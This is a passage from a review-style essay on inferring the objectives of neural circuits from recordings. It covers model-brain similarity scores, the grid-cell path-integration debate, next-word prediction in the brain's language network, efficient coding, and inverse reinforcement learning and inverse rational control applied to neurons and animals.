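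Han and colleagues made the test easier than a real experiment would be. Their recordings had no noise and covered 3,000 units per layer, whereas they estimate that neuroscientists typically record a few hundred neurons across all visual areas combined. The right architecture was always among the candidates. They used 3,200 images of artificial objects from the Brain-Score benchmark.

Regression identified the correct architecture for most layers but the wrong one for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. In some layers of ResNet18, CORnet-S scored best, so a neuroscientist with these results would have wrongly concluded that ResNet18 had recurrent connections. In other layers the correct network scored best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

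Han and colleagues also tried *centred kernel alignment*, a close relative of RSA. It always ranked the correct architecture first, although some wrong ones scored nearly as high. When they recorded every unit in a layer instead of 3,000, the correct network scored highest by a large margin.

In a real experiment, however, no candidate has exactly the brain's architecture. Han and colleagues ran a more realistic test in which they left the target's exact architecture out of the candidates and asked only whether the target was convolutional or a transformer. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets. The scores of the two families overlapped in almost every layer, and the difference between them was not significant in 10 of the target layers with regression and in 15 with centred kernel alignment. A researcher who tested only a few networks of each kind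 could easily have picked the wrong family.

Results were similar for recordings from real macaques, where the scores of 15 networks had a standard deviation of only 0.016 in IT and 0.023 in V4. AlexNet also predicted the brain at least as well as it predicted a copy of itself trained from a different random start. Han and colleagues infer that such scores may be close to the limit of what they can show about a system's design.

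They varied the architecture but not the objective, so they didn't test the fifth step directly. One could test it by training copies of one architecture on different objectives and using one of the copies as the target. Even a good result would only partly apply to brains, because the brain's architecture differs from every candidate's, and this mismatch might affect the scores more than the objective does.

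### Fewer units and a different measure

A regression can predict a neuron's responses more easily when it can use thousands of units. Yerxa and colleagues therefore selected only the most useful units for each neuron, from 5 up to 1,000, and fitted a weighted sum of those. This limit separated trained networks from untrained ones more clearly. In V1, the untrained network predicted responses nearly as well as the one trained to classify photographs, but only when the regression could use hundreds of units. In V2, the networks differed mainly in how much their few best units could predict, and additional units helped all of them by about the same amount.

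An untrained network can apparently score fairly well by predicting a neuron's responses from a combination of many units, each only weakly related to the neuron. A trained network is more likely to have a few units that respond much as the neuron does. Limiting the number of units used in the prediction therefore helps distinguish the effect of training from that of architecture, although it doesn't show which objective was responsible.

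Yerxa and colleagues also found differences between objectives. They designed a network whose three stages correspond to V1, V2 and V4. Each stage learns, without labels, to respond similarly to successive frames of an artificial video and differently to different videos. They compared it with networks based on the same AlexNet architecture and trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Their network predicted the responses of neurons in all three areas better than the ordinary classifier did, but only about as well as a classifier trained to resist small, misleading changes to its images.

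Part of the gain came from training each stage separately on its own objective. The scores dropped modestly when Yerxa and colleagues kept the objective but let errors from later stages adjust earlier ones, and also when only the last stage had an objective. This could mean that the brain has different objectives at different stages, as Marblestone and colleagues proposed. But training each stage separately might produce more brain-like features even if the brain's stages don't have different objectives.

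*Why All Roads Don't Lead to Rome* (Ghosh, Chorghay and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that requires no map between units and neurons. For each area, it finds the directions in which responses to many images vary most and ranks them by variance. In most of the human visual areas studied, the variance fell roughly in inverse proportion to rank, so the tenth direction had about a tenth of the variance of the first. In certain higher areas, including parts of the temporal lobe, the variances didn't fit such a curve well. Regression discards this sort of information, since it fits equally well from units x and y as from x and 10y.

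Ghosh and colleagues saw the same departure from the curve in artificial networks when they changed the objective. They first trained a ResNet-18 with Barlow Twins, an objective that uses no labels, and the network's variances followed the curve. After they trained it further to recognise labelled images, its accuracy improved but its variances no longer fitted the curve well. They propose that the general-purpose objective leads the network to keep as many features of the images as possible, whereas the labelled task leads it to keep a limited set and suppress the rest. On this view, the higher brain areas that depart from the curve may have more specialised objectives than the areas that follow it.

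This is the most direct case for inferring something about an objective from a snapshot of the visual system, because the same network changed when its objective did. But Ghosh and colleagues tested only one architecture and one label-free objective, and they say researchers have yet to establish that the objective causes the difference. A weak fMRI signal, for example, could also produce a poor fit in a brain area. Even if the explanation is right, the curve would only show whether an objective is general or specialised, and many objectives fit each description.

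### Better images and new situations

The test images also affect how well the scores can identify a network. Han and colleagues compared artificial objects, ImageNet photographs, pictures from the web, and a set of textures and noise. The textures and noise were the worst at distinguishing the correct architecture from the others, even in early layers. Web pictures worked as well as ImageNet photographs or better, even though all the networks were trained on ImageNet. So the test images don't need to match the training images, but it helps if they look natural.

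Brain-Score used textures and noise to test models of V1 and V2. Yerxa and colleagues used recordings made with the same type of images and scored each kind of image separately. The networks predicted the responses of V2 neurons better for natural-looking textures than for noise with matching low-level statistics. In V4, predictions became much worse when the pictures were scrambled over large areas. Most of the networks showed similar patterns, so scoring the images separately revealed more about the limits of all the networks than about which was best. Han and colleagues suggest designing images for which particular candidate models make different predictions. For example, interactions between distant parts of an image could show whether a system has long-range connections.

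A wrong model can predict responses to held-out images well if they are of a familiar kind. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, tested this with a simulated zebrafish larva that swims in response to moving stripes. They knew every connection in its brain circuit. A language model wrote and repeatedly improved programs to predict the activity of 36 units in the circuit from sensory input. The programs learned from three patterns of motion, and Lueckmann and colleagues kept a fourth for a final test.

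On new recordings with the three familiar patterns, the best program's error was almost ten times smaller than that of standard forecasting methods, but its accuracy fell sharply on the fourth pattern. The program also got the circuit wrong. In the simulated fish, one group of units drives another. The program largely left out these connections and instead used connections within the second group, which don't exist in the simulation.

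Even a correct model can score poorly in such a comparison. When Lueckmann and colleagues removed the sensory input from a perfect copy of the circuit, its predictions became less accurate than the average of recent activity, because the copy's activity died down while the original circuit kept receiving input. Many inputs to a real brain go unrecorded, so the best-scoring model may be less like the brain than one that scores badly.

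Lueckmann and colleagues then gave the language model a wiring diagram that showed which connections exist, but not their strengths or whether they excite or inhibit. The best program from this search did much better on the fourth pattern. It also recovered which connections excite and which inhibit, along with their approximate relative strengths. Its error in estimating how the units influence one another was more than 30 times smaller than that of the best program from the first search.

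This experiment was about how a circuit works. A wiring diagram could also make the comparison of objectives fairer, although it doesn't reveal what a circuit was trained on. Researchers could give every candidate network the connections found in a real brain area, train each on a different objective, and test them all on kinds of images they hadn't used to fit the map to the neurons.

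## Two disputed inferences: grid cells and next-word prediction

Comparisons with the visual system mostly produce rankings of networks, but for two other brain systems, researchers have named an objective. They argued that grid cells exist because the brain tracks the body's own movement, and that the human language system is optimised to predict upcoming words. Both arguments rest on similarities between brain recordings and trained networks, and critics have tested both in detail.

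### Grid cells and path integration

An animal can keep track of where it is by adding up its own movements, which is called *path integration*. If it walks five steps north and then two south, it can work out, even in the dark, that it is three steps north of where it began. The neurons most closely linked to path integration are *grid cells*, which neuroscientists discovered about 20 years ago in the medial entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell fires at many places in a room, and these places form a regular hexagonal pattern, like the centres of the cells in a honeycomb.

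Grid cells come in a handful of groups called modules. The cells in a module share a firing pattern, shifted by different amounts, and each module has its own spacing. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain why this arrangement is useful. Suppose a corridor has 12 positions, numbered 0 to 11. One module has three cells, each firing at every third position, and another has four cells, each firing at every fourth. At position 5, the third cell of the first module and the second cell of the second module fire, and they fire together only there. Seven cells can therefore distinguish 12 positions. Updating the code is also easy, because a step to the right always activates the next cell in each module. If each cell fired at randomly scattered positions, the animal would have to learn a separate rule for every combination of cells.

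In 2018 two groups (Cueva and Wei; Banino and others) reported grid-like units in networks they had trained to path-integrate. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, point out that the first group's grids were square and that the second group's units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. They trained their own networks using a simulated animal that wandered around a square room. At every step the network received the animal's velocity and had to output the activity of simulated *place cells*, neurons of the hippocampus that each fire in one or a few places. When Sorscher and colleagues also kept the activity of the hidden units from going below zero, many of these units developed sharp hexagonal grids. They concluded that training a network to path-integrate produces grid cells under simple, biologically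 plausible constraints.

However, the grid pattern depended heavily on the target output. With broad place cells and no limit on activity, the networks learned square grids. Hexagonal grids required both the limit and *centre-surround* place cells, which are active at their own location and suppressed in a ring around it. The same held for a simpler network that took place-cell activity as its input and never path-integrated, so the hexagons didn't depend on path integration.

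A centre-surround target favours one wavelength. Suppose the target outputs at two positions a distance x apart on a line have similarity exp(−x²/2) − ½exp(−x²/8). The strength of the wave with frequency k in this function is proportional to exp(−k²/2) − exp(−2k²), which is zero at k = 0 and greatest at about k = 0.96, a wavelength of about 6.5. Units that vary with this wavelength are the most useful for reproducing the target, and in two dimensions three such waves at 60 degrees to one another add up to a hexagonal grid. Without the second term, the strength is greatest at k = 0, which means no repeating pattern. Making the target twice as wide doubles the wavelength.

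### Eleven thousand networks and a reply

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks to path-integrate, varying the architecture, optimiser, target and many smaller settings. They concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before. Most of the networks learned the task, locating the animal to within 10 cm in a room 2.2 m across. Few developed grids, even though a network counted as having them if a single unit passed a threshold.

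Grids appeared with one specific centre-surround target, a "difference of softmaxes", but not when the target was a pair of coordinates or a set of ordinary Gaussian bumps. Earlier papers had described a difference of two Gaussians, but their code used the softmax version. When Schaeffer and colleagues searched among differences of Gaussians, only one run out of 1,086 did as well, and two repeats of it with different random seeds failed. Nearly every network that formed grids had only one module, and the width of the target determined the grid spacing. When the researchers made the simulated place cells more realistic by giving them several firing locations and a range of sizes, the networks still tracked position accurately, but the grids disappeared. In the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), Fiete says that relaxing any of the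 requirements on the output units makes grids much less likely.

Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022). According to *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), Sorscher's group argued that the existing theory already explained which networks would form grids. They also reported that Gaussian targets could produce lattices with the right settings, and that the centre-surround target worked across a range of widths.

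Schaeffer and colleagues tested these points and found that the new lattices from Gaussian targets were square and came from a more complicated network, in which training randomly silenced half of the relevant units at a time. With less silencing, a lower learning rate or a different optimiser, the lattices disappeared, but path integration was just as good. The reply had reported results for centre-surround targets with widths from 11 to 13 cm. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested widths from 8 to 20 cm, grids again appeared at some widths and not others. Most networks with difference-of-Gaussians targets didn't form lattices even where the theory predicted them.

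The critics are right that path integration alone isn't enough to produce grid cells. Sorscher and colleagues do establish that path-integrating networks can form hexagonal grids, and their theory explains much of when this happens. The summary of their 2023 paper itself lists centre-surround outputs as essential, though its highlights mention only path integration and nonnegative firing. Sensitivity to settings doesn't by itself refute their account, since, as Dorrell and Whittington remark, the brain could have the right ones. The centre-surround place cells are a bigger problem, because nobody has observed them.

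Grid cells may still be related to path integration. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves list path integration among five properties that might together be sufficient to produce grid cells, along with nonnegative activity, a very large coding range, error correction and an even spread of information across cells.

### Objectives that produce several modules

Later work supports this. Dorrell and Whittington computed the best code for position under each of four objectives, always with nonnegative activity and fewer neurons than positions.

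| How the objective measures the quality of the code | Best code without path integration | Best code with path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinearly | Cells with several scattered firing locations | Several grid modules |

A linear objective keeps rewarding a code for pushing apart positions it already distinguishes well. The nonlinear one penalises each pair of positions by exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between their activity patterns. Moving a pair from d = 0 to d = σ reduces the penalty from 1 to 0.61, while moving it from 3σ to 4σ reduces it by only about 0.01. The code therefore gains more from separating positions it still confuses, and combining several modules is a good way to do that. Fiete's group has also trained networks that develop several modules without any place-cell targets, by optimising both path integration and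 the separation of positions in the code. Dorrell and Whittington know of only these two models in which several modules emerge as the best solution, and both use the nonlinear objective, which Dorrell had helped to propose.

Grid cells in the same module have firing patterns that are shifted copies of one another, which is the best evidence that path integration belongs in the objective. These copies are wasteful if the only aim is to encode position, because all the cells in a module confuse the same places. Models that optimise coding alone can produce hexagonal cells, but some of their patterns are rotated by 30 degrees relative to others, which experimenters don't see in animals. Adding path integration to the objective aligns the patterns. A feature is much more informative than a general likeness when one objective favours it and rival objectives penalise it.

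The models still differ from the brain. In the standard recurrent networks that researchers have examined, units with striped firing patterns do the path integration, which still works without the grid units. In the brain, cells that combine a grid pattern with a preferred heading seem to do it, and no model derived from an objective has yet produced such cells together with several modules. Nearly all the theories also predict regular lattices in three-dimensional space, but the cells recorded there fired at irregularly scattered locations.

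Interventions give a different kind of evidence. In mice, removing a type of receptor from a region that includes the entorhinal cortex disrupted grid cells but spared other cells that respond to position. The mice also became worse at path integration. Dorrell and Whittington consider this evidence specific and strong, while Sorscher and colleagues had called the direct evidence scarce because it is hard to separate grid cells from their neighbours. Even an intervention that affected only grid cells would show what they do now, but not which objective shaped them.

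### High scores from the wrong network

Nayebi, Attinger and others reported in 2021 that networks trained on the centre-surround target predict recordings from the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice do. Yet these networks have few grid units and only one module. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that neural predictivity, the score for such predictions, partly reflects how many independent directions the network's activity varies in, because more directions give the regression more ways to fit the recordings. They measure this by the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance in one direction. The ratio is 4 when activity is spread evenly over four directions and 1 when it is confined to one. Architectures with higher ratios had higher neural predictivity. The researchers caution that this is preliminary, but other groups found a similar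 relation in macaque vision and human hearing.

The argument about language relies on the same kind of score. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, for example "never" after "better late than". In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) compared 43 models, most trained on this task or a similar one, with three sets of brain recordings from people reading or listening. The best model, GPT2-xl, predicted two of the sets about as well as the noise in them allowed, and reached 32% of that limit on the third. Models that were better at next-word prediction also had higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Accuracy on other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, did not correlate with brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction, which helps it extract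 meaning.

However, the models they compared differed in size, architecture and training text as well as in objective. They used existing models because retraining many models on many tasks would have taken too many resources. Architecture clearly contributed, since GPT2-xl with random, untrained weights still reached about 51% of the noise limit on average.

### The German translation test

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, offer another explanation for the correlation. To predict the next word, a model must learn about grammar, topic and much else, and features useful for so many purposes may match brain activity whatever the brain's objective is.

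Antonello and Huth took 97 representations from language models, translation systems and simpler tools, and used each to predict fMRI recordings of five people who had listened to about five hours of podcasts. How well a representation predicted the recordings correlated at 0.847 with how well it predicted the next word, which confirmed the earlier finding. They then measured how general each representation was. For each one, they compressed word vectors into 20 numbers that kept the information needed to predict it, and tested how well those numbers predicted the other 96. Generality correlated with the fit to the brain at 0.864, which is not significantly different from 0.847.

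In a third comparison, they scored each representation only by how well it predicted the internal activity of an English-to-German translation system. These scores had a correlation of 0.780 with how well the representations fit the brain data. By the reasoning that favoured next-word prediction, one could conclude that the brain processes English in order to translate it into German, but none of the five listeners spoke fluent German.

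Schrimpf and colleagues found that other tasks don't matter, which seems to conflict with this result. But they measured accuracy on particular tests, while this result is based on how much information a representation carries about other representations. They also write that next-word prediction seems to produce the most generally useful representations, which is the premise of the alternative explanation.

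Antonello and Huth also compared the layers of GPT-2 Small. Next-word prediction improves almost steadily up to the twelfth and last layer, but the ninth fits the brain recordings best. The last layer explained nothing about the recordings that the ninth didn't, in any part of the cortex. If some area represented its guess about the next word as the last layer does, we would expect the last layer to add something there. Within the limits of fMRI, this is decent evidence about what the brain represents. It is little evidence about the brain's training objective, because training on next-word prediction shaped every layer of GPT-2, including the ninth.

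A defender could reply that the brain predicts ideas instead of words. Antonello and Huth find that plausible but want a version precise enough to be shown false. They claim that the model comparisons don't support predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from the errors, but they don't regard their results as evidence against the theory.

### Signs of prediction before the word

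Other researchers have looked for the predictions themselves. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, analysed fMRI recordings of 304 people listening to stories, and found that a language model's activations fit the recordings better when they added information about upcoming words. Goldstein and others found that they could use a word's vector to predict brain activity that occurred well before the listener heard the word.

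Language can create this effect without any prediction in the brain. "Liberty" often follows "Statue of", so a signal that encodes only the current words also carries information about the next one. Antonello (2026), in *Language Models*, describes how Inés Schönmann and others tested this by replacing the brain with two systems that cannot predict anything. One consisted of arbitrary vectors for the current word and the other of the sound of the speech. Both showed the supposed signs of prediction, even after a common correction that subtracts what the current word reveals about the next.

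How researchers divide up the recordings can affect the results as much as which model they use. Brain scans taken close together in time tend to be similar, whatever the person is reading. If an analyst shuffles the scans before setting some aside for testing, most test scans will have near neighbours among those used for fitting. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) examined this problem in recordings of people reading short passages. With shuffled scans, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored best and the middle ones worst. Holding out unbroken stretches of scans reversed the order, and the layer scores from the two methods had a correlation of −0.929 in one experiment and −0.764 in the other. The shuffled scores appeared to depend most on whether a model's activity changed slowly within a passage and differed between passages, which requires no knowledge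 of language. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) argues more generally that a positive score shows a statistical association, and that claims about how the brain is organised need separate, stricter tests.

Still, some of the likeness is real. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model based on GPT selected sentences it predicted would strongly excite or suppress the language network, and the sentences had those effects in new participants. The response depended most on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was. One would expect a system that predicts to be sensitive to surprise, but a system trained to extract meaning might also do more processing on surprising sentences.

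Models that predict words better don't always fit the brain better, either. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites work by Hosseini and others in which models trained on 100 million words fit the brain about as well as models trained on billions, even though the models trained on more words predicted better. Merlin and Toneva found that some of the fit remained after they controlled for prediction accuracy and information about individual words. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) studied how successive layers tend to match successive moments in the brain's response. If next-word prediction were responsible, the match should be worse for surprising words, but the difference between the most expected and the most surprising words was not significant (p = 0.61). *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) still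 treats it as an open question whether brains and models share a predictive objective or just learn from similar input.

### From "would produce it" to "did produce it"

Both arguments go from "this objective is enough to produce the activity" to "this objective produced it". That doesn't follow, because other objectives might be enough too. For grid cells, the premise was also false, since path integration alone was not enough. For language, the original evidence was a correlation across models that differed in many ways, so it didn't show that next-word prediction was enough.

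A similarity between a trained network and a brain supports an objective only to the extent that the similarity would be less likely under other objectives. If networks develop some feature 90% of the time under one objective and 80% of the time under another, finding the feature in a brain raises the odds of the first over the second by only an eighth. The support is weaker if researchers adjusted the first objective until the feature appeared. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this as researchers using grid cells as part of their own loss function. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) reports grid-like behaviour even in networks trained on tasks that don't involve space.

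For language, *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) compares a version of GPT trained to predict the next token with one trained through corrections to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and one trained to do both. Each can be compared with the brain activity of adults in the early stages of learning a language. But the first two models differ in both what they predict and the kind of feedback they get, so if one fit the brain data better, that wouldn't show which difference was responsible.

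According to Antonello and Huth, the case for predictive coding would be much stronger if researchers found a circuit of neurons that makes prediction one of the brain's objectives when it learns language. They expect such a circuit to be hard to find without direct access to the circuits that process language.

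## Inferring a circuit's objective from its recorded activity

Most of the comparisons in the last two sections required training a network on each objective to be tested. For some circuits, a theorist can instead calculate which activity would best serve an objective. In a few cases, a theorist can also work backwards from recorded activity to the objective for which it would be optimal.

### Efficient coding

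Normative models of the senses often start from *efficient coding*, the hypothesis that sensory neurons carry as much information about the animal's surroundings as noise and energy costs allow. Take a neuron that either fires or stays silent after each flash of a lamp, and always responds in the same way to the same brightness. If it fires after a fraction p of the flashes, its response carries

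H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information about the brightness. This is greatest when p is 0.5. If firing also uses energy worth c bits, the neuron should maximise H(p) − cp, and the best fraction is 1/(1 + 2^c). With a cost of 2 bits, the neuron should fire after 20% of the flashes.

Someone who records a neuron that fires after 20% of flashes could therefore call it optimal by setting c to 2. But any fraction below a half would fit some value of c, so the match is weak evidence of optimality unless they have measured the cost separately. Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, warn that theorists often adjust such trade-offs by hand until the predictions look right, which can amount to overfitting. The example also does not determine which flashes the neuron should respond to, since any 20% of them would be equally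 good.

The theorist also has to decide what the objective penalizes. Most models penalize activity. Vastola and Gershman (2026), in *Temporal Smoothness Constraints on Efficient Neurobiological Codes Imply Temporal Specialization*, also penalize rapid changes, with a larger penalty for slow circuits. In the most informative code under this penalty, slow neurons represent slowly changing features of the stimulus and fast neurons represent quickly changing ones. But if all the neurons have the same time scale, many mixtures of these features are equally good, so the objective doesn't determine what any single neuron should do.

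### When an objective determines the activity

In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) work out when such ambiguity disappears. They describe a population's activity by a table of similarities between stimuli. To get the entry for two stimuli, they multiply each neuron's responses to the two and add up the products over all neurons. Many objectives are convex in this table, including minimizing energy use while requiring that a weighted sum of the activity can recover some target. A convex problem is shaped like a bowl, so if no small change to the table improves the objective, no large change will either. The proof requires more neurons than stimuli.

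The table doesn't always determine how individual neurons respond. Suppose two neurons respond to stimulus A with rates 1 and 0.5, and to stimulus B with rates 0.5 and 1. Rates of 1.12 and 0 for A, and 0.89 and 0.67 for B, give the same similarities and use the same energy. But if the first neuron responds only to A and the second only to B, the only other responses with the same similarities come from swapping the neurons, because any others would need a negative firing rate. Dorrell and colleagues prove more generally that if the neurons' responses are different enough from one another, every optimal solution contains the same responses.

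That partly justifies studying neurons one at a time, as many experimenters do. But it doesn't make the objective identifiable, because two objectives can have the same best activity, just as squared and absolute error had the same best weight.

### Neurons as agents

In *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, Chalk, Tkačik and Marre avoid guessing the objective by applying inverse reinforcement learning to neurons. They treat each neuron as an agent whose only choice is whether to fire. Its environment consists of the other neurons and the external input. At every time step one randomly selected neuron chooses again, and the network earns a reward that depends on which neurons are active and on the input. The neurons jointly maximise

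average reward − λ Σᵢ Iᵢ,

where Iᵢ is the information that neuron i's firing carries about the rest of the network and the input. This second term is the *coding cost*. It is zero for a neuron that fires at random at its average rate whatever happens around it, and the constant λ sets its price. An optimal neuron departs from its average rate only where this leads the network to more valuable states.

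If there is no external input, the reward follows directly from the recorded activity:

r(σ) = k Σᵢ log[p(σᵢ | others) / p(σᵢ)] + C.

Here σ is the state of the whole network and σᵢ is the state of neuron i, firing or silent. The denominator is how often the neuron is in that state overall, and the numerator is how often it is in that state when the other neurons' states match σ. The constants k and C only set the units and the zero point.

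For example, suppose two neurons each fire half the time and are in the same state 80% of the time. With k = 1 and C = 0, each neuron contributes log(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47 when they agree, for a total reward of 0.94. When they disagree, each contributes log(0.2/0.5) ≈ −0.92, for a total of −1.83. The formula therefore implies that this circuit's objective is for the two neurons to agree.

No such formula exists when the network receives an external input, so Chalk and colleagues search for the reward that makes the recorded activity most likely. They tested this on a simulated network of eight neurons whose input had two possible values. The reward was 1 if exactly two neurons fired for one input value or exactly six for the other, and 0 otherwise. After optimising the network, they inferred the reward from its activity, letting each of the 512 combinations of network state and input have its own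 value. The inferred rewards fell into two clusters, and the higher cluster contained only the combinations with the right number of neurons firing. This rule would have been hard to guess from the responses of individual neurons.

The inferred rewards concentrated around the two true values as the number of samples grew. Chalk and colleagues also used the inferred reward to predict how the network would adapt if one input became rarer or a neuron died. They calculated the best activity for the inferred reward under the new conditions and compared it with the best activity for the true reward. These predictions also became more accurate with more data. They apply only once the network has fully adapted. Chalk and colleagues also had to adjust λ by hand to keep the average coding cost constant.

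Another simulation addressed the problem of guessing which features of a stimulus matter. Seven neurons received input from seven pixels and encoded, as efficiently as possible, whether at least four pixels were on. Each neuron's firing changed smoothly with the number of pixels that were on, with no sign of a threshold at four. But for any given state of the network, the inferred reward took only two values, one for images with at least four pixels on and one for the rest. An investigator who had never thought of this threshold could have discovered it from the inferred reward.

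### Larger networks and other costs

Chalk and colleagues tested the method only on simulated networks. They note that it would be hard to use on large recordings because the number of possible states doubles with each neuron. A complete reward function for 100 neurons would need about 10³⁰ values, so researchers would have to restrict the form of the reward in advance.

They show the effect of such restrictions with a ring of 12 neurons that earned a reward when exactly four adjacent neurons were active. They approximated the value of each state with one number per neuron and one per pair, 78 in all. This gave only 78 equations for the rewards of 4,096 states, so they tried three further assumptions: that few states carry any reward, that the reward is a sum over pairs of neurons, or that it depends only on how many neurons are active. All three fit the true reward reasonably well in the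 states the network visited, but only the first two correctly predicted how the network would change if the coding cost rose.

Even in a small network, the inferred objective is unique only because of the analyst's assumptions. Cao and colleagues showed that a noisy agent's behaviour determines its reward function only up to one free number per state. Chalk and colleagues remove this freedom by assuming a particular coding cost and a reward that depends only on the state, not on the action.

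Assuming a different cost changes the reward inferred from the same recording. Suppose two neurons fire independently, each 10% of the time. Under the cost that Chalk and colleagues assume, firing at the average rate has zero cost, so the formula gives every state the same reward. Cao and colleagues instead gave their agent a bonus for spreading its choices evenly. With that cost, 0.5 replaces p(σᵢ) in the formula. Each neuron then contributes −1.61 (log(0.1/0.5)) to the reward when it fires and 0.59 (log(0.9/0.5)) when it is silent, so the circuit appears to have silence as its objective.

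Real neurons also face constraints on spiking and wiring. Chalk and colleagues note that if the analyst leaves out a constraint, its effect can end up in the inferred reward, making states with many spikes look less desirable than they are. The method may then predict the circuit's activity well but misdescribe its function.

### How close to optimal?

Chalk and colleagues assume that a circuit is exactly optimal for an unknown objective, whereas Młynarski and colleagues propose an objective and measure how close the circuit comes to being optimal for it. They assign each possible setting θ of the circuit's parameters a probability proportional to exp(βU(θ)), where U is how well that setting serves the objective. If β is 0, all settings are equally likely, and the larger β is, the more the probability concentrates on the best ones. They estimate β from recordings and convert it to a score,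 which is 0 for the average random setting and 1 for the best possible one.

Unlike Chalk and colleagues, they applied their method to data from real animals:

| Circuit | Proposed objective | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 250 neurons in macaque V1 | Respond strongly to few natural images and weakly to the rest | 0.69 |
| 117 output neurons of the rat retina | Signal only what earlier light levels did not predict | 0.85 |
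| The same retinal neurons | Track the current light level | Below 0 |
| 126 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | Keep the wiring to muscles short | Above 0.9 |

The retinal result is the most informative, because the same neurons scored well on one objective and worse than random on its rival. In V1, Młynarski and colleagues also tested each neuron against a million random receptive fields (the patterns of light that neurons respond to). Of the 250 neurons, 204 scored higher than 95% of the random fields, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Scores varied a good deal around the average. One group of 135 neurons scored 0.94, another of 95 scored 0.52, and the remaining 20 scored about 0.

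Doing better than random receptive fields is a weak test, because other objectives that favour small, smooth receptive fields might also pass it. Młynarski and colleagues present the V1 analysis as a demonstration rather than a conclusion, and they caution that the more freely one can adjust the objective, the easier it is to find a circuit optimal. For the worm, they had to estimate from the data how steeply the penalty on a connection rises with its length. The estimated exponent was 1.6 for connections to muscles and about 0.5 for connections between neurons.

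### An animal's beliefs and costs

An animal can look far from optimal because it misunderstands its task. Skalse and Abate found that a small error in an observer's model of the world can badly distort the reward the observer infers. The same is true if the animal is the one mistaken and the observer doesn't know it. *Inverse rational control* therefore infers the animal's beliefs and goals together. It assumes that the animal acts rationally given its beliefs, even if those beliefs are false.

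*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) tested the method on a simulated animal that moved between two boxes. Food appeared and disappeared in each box at random, and a coloured light gave an unreliable hint about whether food was there. In the first box, food appeared with probability 0.15 per time step, but the animal believed this was 0.2. It was wrong about the other probabilities too. Opening a box reduced its reward by 0.3 of the value of a piece of food, and each step of travel reduced it by 0.2.

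Wu and colleagues used 5,000 time steps of what the simulated animal saw and did to search for the beliefs and costs that made its actions most likely. The estimates were close to the true values, and a new simulated animal with the estimated values behaved much like the first. They could also track the animal's changing confidence that each box contained food. However, comparing the true and estimated values showed a trade-off, with greater optimism about finding food going with a higher cost of opening a box. An animal that expects more food but dislikes pressing the button more opens the boxes about as often as one that expects less food and dislikes pressing it less.

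Neural recordings could help distinguish between such explanations. In *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020), Wu, Pitkow and others extend the method to neural activity. They first infer the animal's beliefs from its behaviour, then look for a pattern of activity that represents those beliefs. They then check whether the pattern changes from moment to moment as the beliefs should, and whether it predicts the animal's actions. Pitkow told Medical Xpress (2020) that if the pattern and the beliefs change in parallel, researchers can be confident they have captured part of the computation behind the animal's thoughts. Here, too, the test used simulated agents and simulated neurons.

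Chen (2022), in *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, later reported the first application of the behavioural half to experimental data, from monkeys that used a joystick to steer towards a target that had briefly appeared on a screen. *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques* describes wireless recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that were free to choose where and when to look for food. A compressed version of the neural activity predicted the monkeys' next choices better than the true state of the task did, as would be expected if the activity reflects the animal's own view of the task. This supports looking for beliefs in the prefrontal cortex, but it doesn't identify what the monkeys were maximising.

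Monkeys can't tell researchers whether an inferred objective is correct. *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* therefore tested its method on people first. The researchers told human participants which of two objectives to follow in a balancing task, and confirmed that they could identify the objective from the participants' movements. They then applied the same criteria to monkeys, whose behaviour on the task was similar. The method works for a choice between two known objectives, and it assumes that a monkey and a person who move alike have the same objective.

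These methods recover an animal's learned goal. That goal can include avoiding the effort of pressing a button, which the experimenter who trained the animal with food may never have considered.

### Circuits with no objective, or with several

A circuit may not be optimal for anything. Chalk and colleagues acknowledge that their results could mislead if a network is only roughly optimal, and their formula does not show when this is the case. If the two neurons that agree 80% of the time do so only because of accidental wiring, the formula still assigns them a reward for agreeing. In Cashin-Garbutt (2021), *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*, Pitkow similarly concedes that if a rational explanation of an animal's behaviour fits badly, the researchers may not have found the right reason.

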